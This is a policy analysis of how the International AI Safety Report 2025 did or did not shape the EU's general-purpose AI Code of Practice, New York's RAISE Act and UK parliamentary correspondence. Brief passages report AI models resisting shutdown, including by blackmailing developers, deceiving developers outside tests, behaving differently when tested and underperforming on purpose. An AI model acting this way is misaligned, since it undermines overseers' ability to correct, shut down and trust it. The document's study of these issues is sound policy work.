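The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, it is a product-safety law, and such laws rely heavily on harmonised standards, the detailed operational rules that European standards bodies write. General-purpose AI had no such standards yet, so Article 56 provided for a code of practice to use in the meantime.

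The Act's duties depend on how capable a model is. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Under Article 55, providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

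Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Those that don't must still comply and show it some other way. The Code therefore carries more legal weight than California's expert report but less than a statute. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, as the European Commission had planned, about three weeks after the Code came out.

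The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, which amount to roughly this procedure:

1. The company writes a safety framework that explains how it will judge and manage risk.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory, and it must look for others.
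3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report justifying the release.
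6. After release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The company must also let qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for suitable testers and found none. California's legislature removed compulsory audits from SB 53, so on this point the EU came closer to the Californian experts' "trust but verify" principle than California did.

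### Who wrote it, and when

The AI Office left the drafting to 13 outside experts (five chairs and eight vice-chairs). It chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake, and gave them organisational support and legal advice. They divided into four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald led risk assessment, Bengio led technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake led governance.

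The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs and vice-chairs also wrote two sets of answers to common questions and an explainer, which one vice-chair put on an unofficial website alongside the final text (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

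The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 14 November 2024 and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) on 19 December, before the 2025 Report was published on 29 January 2025. The third draft came out on 11 March and the final text in July. Anything already in the December draft therefore cannot have come from the published 2025 Report, although it could have come from the Interim Report or from people who were working on both the Code and the 2025 Report.

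### What the chairs cited

Nearly all the references in the final safety chapter are to EU law. Samwald and colleagues also mention *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, as an example of guidance a company can check its security against. They cite the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI, as an example of an initiative whose information companies may have to consider.

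The first draft does not refer to any edition of the International AI Safety Report either. In its conclusion, the chairs credited the G7 Code of Conduct, the Bletchley Declaration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The chairs mentioned the Interim Report in the second draft, where they listed the considerations they had used to decide which risks to include. One was "coverage", meaning that major international frameworks and guidance already recognised the risk well enough. Their examples of such documents were the G7 code, the Interim Report, an interim report from a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

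The chairs cited the Interim Report by name but did not rely on it substantively. They introduced it and three other documents with "such as", and the other three could have supported the criterion on their own. Coverage in these documents was also only one of several considerations, which included whether harm could spread quickly, whether it would be irreversible, and whether a model's provider could realistically assess it. The chairs did treat the Interim Report as evidence that governments and experts took a risk seriously, which is close to what its sponsors had wanted it for.

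By July the whole list of examples had gone. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues wrote only that they had taken "international approaches" into account, and cited Article 56 and recital 110 of the AI Act. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose.) The list had also included G7, UN and OECD documents, so its removal was probably not a judgement on Bengio's report in particular.

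The more likely explanation is legal. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office warned that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code, and that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines instead. The wording of the Act was therefore a safer basis for the list than reports that would soon be out of date.

The RAND study influenced the Code's security standard, though the final text gives it less prominence. In December the chairs wanted companies to protect unreleased models "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", one of RAND's five security levels. In July they cited the study only as an example and defined the standard themselves. Companies must defend against attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This definition is almost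 the same as RAND's own description of this class of attacker, but it does not refer to RAND.

RAND's study was useful to the chairs because it contains graded standards that companies can be judged against. The 2025 Report has none because its rules forbid recommendations. The Report would have been a more natural reference if the Code had still tied companies' duties to scientific consensus, as its second draft did. That draft defined "state-of-the-art" tests as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. The final definition refers instead to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

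### The people who worked on both

At least four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, also worked on the 2025 Report. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Bengio's working group, was a lead writer of the report, and Schaake was a senior adviser. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency and one of the main writers of California's expert report, belonged to the 2025 Report's writing group. Bengio, Privitera and Schaake are among the nine people named on the cover of the Code's safety chapter. An AI Office adviser also held the EU's seat on the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

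Because of this overlap, ignorance of the report cannot explain the missing citation. The report's evidence also very likely came up in the drafting, since Bengio and Privitera had spent a year reviewing it.

The chairs began work on the Code in October 2024, while Bengio and his colleagues were still finishing the 2025 Report, so an idea that appears in both could have passed from either document to the other. It could also have come from something that Bengio or Privitera believed before starting either project.

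Bengio's role in the risk list was also less direct than his title might suggest. Samwald's group handled risk identification, while Bengio's handled safeguards. The chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups introduced their part of the drafts jointly, so he shared responsibility for the list with eight others. They were also writing for an AI Office that supplied legal advice and for companies that could refuse to sign.

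The overlap may have discouraged a citation. The AI Office had chosen the chairs partly for their independence, and companies that disliked the Code could have complained if Bengio had cited his own report in it as an authority. This is speculation, but the Californian case shows why such a complaint would have had some force, since people who had worked on the 2025 Report praised it in a document for the governor.

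### The two risk lists compared

In an appendix to the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues list four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* (CBRN) risks, from AI that helps to cause attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- *Loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
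- *Cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that AI makes possible.
- *Harmful manipulation*, the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The 2025 Report has a section on each of 13 risks. The table shows where each one ended up in the Code.

| Risk in the 2025 Report | The report's category | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
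| Harm to individuals through fake content | Malicious use | Abuse material and intimate images are examples to consider; scams are not named |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Malicious use | Specified risk, with a wider definition |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Specified risk |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Malicious use | Specified risk, with radiological and nuclear added |
| Unreliable answers | Malfunctions | Possible source of risk |
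| Bias | Malfunctions | Possible source of risk; discrimination is an example to consider |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Specified risk |
| Labour market | Systemic risks | Not named; "economic security" comes closest |
| Global divide in AI research | Systemic risks | Not named |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risks | Not named; "concentration of power" comes closest |
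| Environment | Systemic risks | Example to consider |
| Privacy | Systemic risks | Example to consider |
| Copyright infringement | Systemic risks | Separate chapter |

Each of the Code's four specified risks has a counterpart in the report, but the definitions often differ. The report describes loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Code's definition is met when people cannot reliably shut down or correct a single model. A company might face and fix that problem without coming close to the report's scenario.

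The Code also covers a broader range of manipulation than the report, which concentrates on fake content that malicious actors use to sway the public. The chairs included personalised persuasion over a long conversation, so a chatbot that gradually misled one finance minister could qualify.

The largest difference is in the meaning of "systemic". In the 2025 Report, a systemic risk comes from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the harm can occur even if nobody misuses the technology or makes a mistake. If many firms replace junior staff with AI that works as intended, the effect on employment is a systemic risk in this sense.

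Samwald and colleagues break the AI Act's definition of systemic risk into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. And that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses and people who use it.

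The International AI Safety Report does not class any of the Code's four specified systemic risks as systemic. It lists three under malicious use and one under malfunctions, and its own six systemic risks are all absent from the Code's specified list. A reader who searched both documents for "systemic risk" would therefore find almost no agreement, although the two groups of experts had similar concerns about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

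The two meanings overlap a little. Under the Act, a risk can have a significant impact because of a model's reach, and the chairs list dependence on reach as a feature that can make a risk systemic. Widespread job losses might therefore count in law if they came specifically from the most advanced models, but the chairs chose not to make any risk of that kind compulsory.

### Other possible sources for the four risks

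Lawmakers, governments and companies had all published similar lists of risks before the 2025 Report. The most important for the Code is recital 110 of the AI Act. It gives examples of systemic risk that "international approaches" had already identified, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report, so neither edition of the Report could have been a source for the recital.

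The recital's language came largely from two international texts of autumn 2023. The passage on control follows the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Much of the rest closely follows the G7 Code of Conduct. In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and tracking four categories of risk.

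| Source | Weapons | Control | Cyber | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Code of Conduct, October 2023 | CBRN | Self-replication | Offensive cyber capabilities | Disinformation |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Issues of control | Cybersecurity | Disinformation |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | CBRN | Model autonomy | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
| AI Act, recital 110, approved March 2024 | CBRN | Issues of control; self-replication | Offensive cyber capabilities | Disinformation |
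| Interim Report, May 2024 | Dual-use science | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion |
| First draft of the Code, November 2024 | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Persuasion and manipulation |

The Seoul commitments are more likely to have shaped the Code's procedure than its list of risks, because the companies promised to manage "severe risks" without saying which ones. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" without enough mitigation. The chairs used the same word for the same idea in their first draft. In the second, they cited the commitments by name when explaining why companies should disclose any role that outsiders play in decisions to release a model.

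The main evidence that the Interim Report influenced the Code's first draft is their shared vocabulary. "Cyber offence" and "loss of control" are headings in the report and names of risks in the draft. The chairs also described CBRN risks as "dual-use science risks", which is very close to the report's heading for its section on weapons. None of these three phrases appears in Recital 110. Bengio and Privitera were also involved in both documents, so the Interim Report probably influenced how the chairs labelled the risks, even though they did not cite it in that draft. This evidence is not proof, because the labels were common among AI safety researchers.

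Recital 110 of the AI Act is a stronger source for the Code's substance than the 2025 Report. The Act required the chairs to take international approaches into account, and the recital lists risks those approaches had identified. Some of its details appear in the Code's final text, such as lower barriers to entry for people who want to design, acquire or use weapons. The Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which points to the recital because the 2025 Report's section covers only biological and chemical attacks.

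Changes made to the Code after January 2025 are another test of the 2025 Report's influence. All four specified risks were already in the December draft, under slightly different names. Between then and July, the chairs removed a fifth, large-scale illegal discrimination, from the compulsory list. This moved the Code further from both recital 110 and the 2025 Report, which treats biased outputs as an established harm. The final list most closely resembles OpenAI's four categories of 2023. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, so the chairs were not simply copying the company's current practice.

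The Code's response to uncertainty also predates the 2025 Report. In the December draft, the chairs invoked the precautionary principle, already part of the EU treaties, for risks that scientific data are too poor to assess fully. The Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" and recommends neither acting early nor waiting for stronger evidence. The chairs chose early action and asked companies to extrapolate from current trends when looking for risks.

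The Code also resembles the 2025 Report on testing, which the Report found unreliable. Under the final Code, companies must show that their results hold outside the test environment, try to draw out a model's full abilities, and allow for the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. The chairs had included versions of all three requirements by December, so these too predate the Report.

### The dispute over speculative harms

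Some critics thought the chairs had put uncertain future dangers ahead of harms that people were already suffering. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested to the Commission that the third draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The evidence in the 2025 Report supports this description of the list. The Code's specified risks include none of the harms that the Report treats as established, such as non-consensual intimate images and biased outputs, but they do include three that it treats as emerging: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. If the chairs had ranked risks by the strength of the Report's evidence, the list would have looked very different.

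The chairs' answer rests on the legal definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much older and weaker models can produce fake intimate images. In the second draft, the chairs had also asked whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess the risk. That is difficult for discrimination in hiring because it depends partly on how an employer uses the model. The precautionary principle also gave them a reason to include grave risks before the evidence was complete.

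This is a good answer for fake images but a weaker one for discrimination. In December the chairs wrote that they had used these considerations to identify the listed risks, which included discrimination. They explained that many companies might build products on one biased model and so spread its bias to large numbers of people. That argument concerns scale, which the Act's definition covers. The definition did not change before July, so it cannot by itself explain why the chairs made assessing discrimination compulsory in one version but not the other.

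Of the four risks, "speculative" also describes loss of control better than it describes cyberattacks or biological weapons. The 2025 Report's experts disagreed widely about loss of control, and concern about biological weapons had already led Anthropic to add its precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

The chairs included the documented harms in the final text as examples that companies must draw on when they look for further systemic risks. The examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, public mental health and the environment. Each company decides whether any of these risks is systemic for its model. It must treat the four specified risks as systemic, however, and define measurable tiers for them based on the model's capabilities. If a company finds that discrimination is a systemic risk, it may use another standard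 if tiers do not suit that risk. The critics were therefore right that the code treats the two groups of harms unequally.

The International AI Safety Report could still affect how companies apply the Code when they search for further risks. In that search, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel, and other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose. If the Office endorsed the report, signatories would have to take its findings into account. Companies can also use the report without an endorsement, since the chairs suggest literature reviews and forecasts as ways of gathering information about a risk. Evidence of such use would appear mainly in the reports that companies send to the AI Office. Companies publish only summaries of these, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

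## New York's RAISE Act

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The 2025 Report had come out five weeks earlier. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a matching bill in the Senate on 27 March, and both houses passed the legislation on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite most of it.

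Gounardes and Bores quoted the 2025 Report in press releases promoting the bill. The Report does not appear in the March text, the June text or the agreed amendments, and Gounardes did not mention it when he spoke for the bill in the Senate.

### How the bill changed

The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied mainly to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before releasing such a model, a company had to publish a plan for testing it, protecting it from theft and reducing the risk of "critical harm". It also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

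Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model acting with little human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, had already included safety plans, outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. It is a much more likely source for these rules in the RAISE Act than the 2025 Report.

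Legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before the June vote. Bores's office believed that state labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. California's expert report, published five days after the vote, recommended the kind of third-party assessment that New York's legislators had removed.

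The Legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes Hochul as an active user of this method. Gounardes introduced the changes to the RAISE Act on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

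The amendments replaced much of the June text with wording from California's SB 53 but kept several of New York's own provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the strictest duties | More than $100 million spent on training | More than $100 million spent on training | Annual revenue above $500 million |
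| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit | Compulsory | None | None |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
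| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The most important provision the amendments removed was the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The June text would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release even if the company had published everything it should. The amended act lets a company release a model that state officials consider dangerous, as long as it publishes a safety framework, follows it and describes the risks honestly.

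The 72-hour deadline also covers fewer events than it did in June. Theft of a model's weights originally counted as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now, as in California, it counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. In the New York State Senate release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores presented the deadline and the $3 million fine as improvements on California's law. Both were improvements, but the Legislature had voted for fines of up to $30 million six months earlier.

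New York went further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the law. Large developers fund the office, which can write rules and consider asking companies for more information. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change the law.

### Where the sponsors cited the 2025 Report

The table separates the official record from press and advocacy statements.

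| Document | Date | Names the 2025 Report? | What it offers on severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Official:* March text | 27 March 2025 | No | Definitions only |
| *Official:* June text | 9 June 2025 | No | Definitions only |
| *Official:* Gounardes's Senate speech | 12 June 2025 | No | Warnings from scientists and AI executives |
| *Official:* agreed amendments | 8 January 2026 | No | A general finding about catastrophic risk |
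| *Advocacy:* opponents' joint letter | 12 May 2025 | No | Harms described as "theoretical" |
| *Press:* release on passage | 12 June 2025 | Yes | The Report, OpenAI's tests, cases of misuse |
| *Press:* release on Europe's Code | 21 August 2025 | Yes | The Report and California's expert report |
| *Press:* release on signing | 19 December 2025 | Yes | The Report and California's expert report |

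On the day the bill passed, Gounardes (2025) wrote in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that the 2025 Report had warned that "near-future AI systems" might lead to "large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and to society losing control over general-purpose AI.

The quotation is accurate. It keeps the Report's British spelling, and the release links to the Report, so someone in the senator's office probably looked at the original rather than a summary.

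But "near-future" is Gounardes's own addition. The Report listed these as emerging risks, and its experts disagreed about whether such harm was years or decades away. Gounardes presented something close to the shorter estimate as the Report's conclusion. California's experts made a similar mistake when they turned "years" into "months", which also made the danger look closer than it did in the Report.

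Gounardes also wrote that "a panel of expert advisors" had led the Report, but Bengio led it and the panel advised him. In December the sponsors added that the advisers came from 30 countries. Readers could easily have concluded that 30 governments had approved the warning, although having a seat on the panel did not commit a government to anything.

The quoted list begins with effects on the labour market, which the RAISE Act does not address. The other risks it names, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, are much closer to the bill's subject.

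Gounardes (2025) used the same quotation on 21 August in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. This release also quotes California's expert report, which it links to and calls "one recent report", on how the opportunity to govern AI well might not last. In December the sponsors cited both reports again and called the Californian one "another recent report", as if the two were independent. But California's experts had taken much of their account of the risks from the 2025 Report, which several of them had helped to write.

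The December release also made the quotation seem to support a different claim. The sponsors wrote that experts increasingly agreed the "policy window" for dealing with severe risks might soon close, and cited the 2025 Report immediately afterward, although the Report finds no such consensus.

The quotation travelled into the trade press as well. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* used part of it to show that experts shared the sponsors' concerns.

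In all three releases, the 2025 Report helps justify a bill whose main provisions the sponsors had already chosen. This use is symbolic, and we can learn little from it about whether the Report influenced the bill.

### The other evidence for severe harm

The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 without debate, according to the official transcript (New York State Senate, *Regular Session*, 2025). Gounardes spoke only to explain his vote. He cited leading computer scientists, the heads of AI companies, and a *New York Times* article published the week before by Anthropic's chief executive. Gounardes said the chief executive had asked government to make companies write safety plans.

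Gounardes also overstated his evidence when he told the Senate that AI "right now is fully capable of" creating chemical and biological weapons. His press release that day was more careful, quoting OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, along with the "on the cusp" warning about novices that California's experts also cited. The 2025 Report would not have supported his Senate statement either, since it treats AI-enabled biological attacks as an emerging risk.

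The release listed misuse that had already happened, including surveillance of citizens in China, scams run from Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network". These cases show that people use American AI models to do harm. Gounardes did not claim that any came near the bill's threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion, so they are better evidence for a law on fraud or surveillance than for the RAISE Act.

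In the Assembly, Bores answered questions for about 90 minutes. When asked what problem the bill would prevent, he cited bioterrorism and AI models that had resisted shutdown, even by blackmailing their developers. Jacob Blumencranz, another Assembly member, asked why a plane crash that killed 87 people would not count as critical harm when one that killed 110 would. Bores replied that any threshold involves a choice. He said existing law could deal with harm after it happened, and the bill was about extreme cases that developers should plan for in advance.

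After the vote, the sponsors mostly cited the industry's own words and actions. On 31 July, the New York State Senate's *Sam Altman is Right* (2025) quoted the head of OpenAI saying that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". In August, the sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the EU's Code of Practice. They argued that companies that could accept those rules voluntarily could hardly call New York's impossible. The signings were evidence that the bill was practical, but did not show how dangerous AI was.

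Bores and Spence (2025) made a more general appeal in November. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, they argued that protecting the public is the basic job of public employees and that unchecked AI creates new risks.

For this purpose, company statements had the advantages of being newer than the 2025 Report and coming from firms with a reason to play down the danger. Their weakness, as in California's expert report, was that the companies were judging their own products.

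### What the opponents argued

The nine signatories of the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) wrote to legislative leaders on 12 May. They included technology trade associations and free-market groups, and their main objections concerned cost, liability and jurisdiction:

- Audits and other checks before release would slow development and hurt small companies most.
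- Developers would have to answer for misuse they could neither foresee nor control, like a carmaker blamed for every accident.
- New York would in effect regulate AI for the whole country, and its rules might conflict with those of other states or the federal government.
- Supporters had not shown that the bill would make AI meaningfully safer, or that its benefits would exceed its costs.

The argument about small companies was weak, because the audits and the rules on release applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training. A company below that threshold had to publish a safety plan before training a frontier model that would take it over, but few small companies could afford such a model. The letter also warned that companies might need approval before releasing a model, though the March text contained no approval process.

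The objection about liability was stronger. The March text could hold a developer responsible if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for someone else to cause harm. The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) narrowed this, holding the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

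The signatories did not mention the 2025 Report or challenge any of its findings. They referred in passing to "unpredictable or theoretical harms" and called the bill premature, which put the burden of proof on its supporters. The risk of acting too early is part of the Report's evidence dilemma, so they could have cited the Report in support. They may have left it out because the dilemma also includes the risk of waiting too long, which would have helped the sponsors, or because they did not need it to argue about cost.

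The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, also opposed the bill, predicting a "de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York. A duty to prevent unreasonable risk is particularly hard for developers of such models to meet because they cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it, though that is also one reason to worry about releasing a dangerous one. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the power the bill gave state officials. The final amendments removed the "unreasonable risk" standard but gave a new state office the power to write rules, so they only partly addressed this objection.

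Lester Chang came closer to disputing the danger itself, telling the Assembly that he could see AI being useful in marketing, fashion and animation, "but I don't see deaths". He did see threats of scams and theft. Another Assembly member, Mary Beth Walsh, asked whether a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that it would. On cost, Bores repeatedly cited an opposition memorandum's estimate that a company would need one full-time employee to comply.

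The argument for federal uniformity had become more pressing by December, when the White House was trying to override state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) refers to that dispute in its title. The amendments included a small concession to uniformity. If the new office approves a federal reporting rule as at least equivalent to New York's, developers can follow that rule instead and send the state copies of their reports.

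### The report's authority and its chair's opinions

In August the sponsors also appealed to "the literal godfathers of AI" without naming them. The phrase usually refers to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. LeCun has long dismissed predictions of AI catastrophe, so the label overstates how much the three agree.

Because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, people could easily mistake his views on a bill for the Report's. The Report's rules forbid it to recommend policies, so it cannot support any bill, but Bengio is free to do so as a scientist and citizen. His support would be worth something to a legislator, because few people know the evidence better. It would still be one person's judgement about what to do, and it would not commit the other contributors, some of whom are much less worried about catastrophe than he is.

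Gounardes and Bores cited the 2025 Report for a claim about risk and presented the case for the law as their own position, but they made the Report sound more certain and more urgent than it was. In California, the Assembly committee made a different mistake by presenting the Report's neutral passage on the evidence dilemma as a warning from Bengio.

### The First Key Update and the final negotiations

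The First Key Update came out on 15 October, four months after the vote and two months before Hochul signed the bill. It contained evidence the sponsors could have used, including that several leading companies had adopted precautionary safeguards against biological misuse. But in their December release, Gounardes and Bores repeated the quotation from January and mentioned neither update.

There is no more sign of the update in the governor's part of the negotiations. The passages of Hochul's approval memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine and Berman and Oberfield quote are about the terms of the deal. In one, she listed 72-hour incident reports among the requirements the agreement would add, although the bill had contained that deadline since March. Her description makes more sense if the negotiators were working from California's text, which allows 15 days, and treating New York's stricter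 rules as additions to it.

Two of the changes resemble findings in the First Key Update, but they have a known source elsewhere. Both were already in SB 53, which Newsom signed 16 days before the update came out. The first change concerns training. The June text counted only the cost of a model's final training run, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also counts computing power for later reinforcement learning, which the update identified as a major source of recent progress. The second requires developers to report a model that deceives them outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The update had discussed models that behave differently when they detect a test.

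The amendments also added legislative findings to the RAISE Act, which had none in March or June. These were a natural place to refer to research, and several closely follow SB 53. One says that policymakers should build "a robust and transparent evidence environment", an idea that California's Legislature had taken from its expert report. Another warns that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". California's version went on to name specific dangers, in words that very probably came from the 2025 Report, but New York's legislators left that passage out.

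## Parliamentary and congressional hearings

Web searches for "International AI Safety Report" and "AI Safety Report" turn up only three citations of the 2025 Report in the records of national legislatures: two letters from a British minister in early 2025 and a briefing by the House of Lords Library. This is a low count for parliamentary records, which should contain more citations than statutes do because a minister or a witness can mention research without having to turn it into law.

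There are probably more hearings that mentioned the report. General search engines index only some transcripts, and neither search phrase would find a speaker who used the older title or just said "Bengio's report". The parliaments' own search engines would be a better test.

The same searches do not show whether the report was cited in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Australian Parliament or the Irish Oireachtas. The US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) records a hearing of 8 May on American computing and innovation. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI held hearings in five months of 2025. Its first interim report called for a coordinated approach across government, led by a new national AI Office, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. The searches could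 easily have missed a citation in the middle of transcripts like these.

The British and Canadian records allow a closer comparison.

| Date | Document or speech | Names the 2025 Report? | Main evidence or authority offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | UK: technology secretary's letter to a committee chair | Yes | The Report itself |
| 24 February 2025 | UK: technology secretary's letter on the AI Security Institute | Yes | Growing AI capabilities; the Report |
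| 24 July 2025 | UK: written answer on awareness of AI risks | No | Two government documents; the Institute |
| 25 November 2025 | Canada: opening statements to a Senate committee | No | Public consultations; business experience |
| 26 November 2025 | Canada: opening statements to a Commons committee | No | Existing law; scientists' warnings |
| 1 December 2025 | Canada: opening statements to the same Commons committee | No | Scientists' warnings |
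| 10 December 2025 | UK: Commons debate on AI safety | No, but an MP quotes Bengio | Scientists' warnings; recent incidents |
| 17 December 2025 | UK: written answer on AI that evades control | No | The Institute |
| Apparently for a debate on 8 January 2026 | UK: House of Lords Library briefing | Yes | The head of MI5; the Report |

### The technology secretary's two letters

On 29 January 2025, the day the Report came out, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the department. Kyle promised to place the Report and his letter in the libraries of both Houses, where any member could read them.

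Kyle (2025) began with the government's new plan for economic growth through AI before turning to the Report. He concluded from the Report that people can enjoy the benefits of AI safely only if someone manages the risks, which let him present safety and growth as parts of one programme. But none of the Report's three main questions concerns benefits, so he could learn little from it about how large they might be.

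He correctly told Onwurah that the Report makes no policy recommendations. He also wrote that it showed significant progress towards an international consensus on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. That claim is fair for established harms but misleading for loss of control and the speed of future progress, on which the experts disagreed widely.

Kyle's letter announced the publication of the Report, which his own government had commissioned. He did not ask Onwurah's committee to do anything with it, so the letter shows only that the Report reached Parliament.

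Kyle's letter of 24 February dealt more with policy. Ten days earlier, at the Munich Security Conference, he had announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other programmes in his department were addressing.

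Near the end, Kyle said the Report warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that Britain must not ignore them.

The Report does discuss such dangers, under the heading of malfunctions. Kyle left out that the experts agreed the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. He also wrote that the Report warns "we must consider" the possibility, which makes a neutral assessment sound like advice. Still, he acknowledged the uncertainty, and he did not make the danger sound more imminent, as the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act later did.

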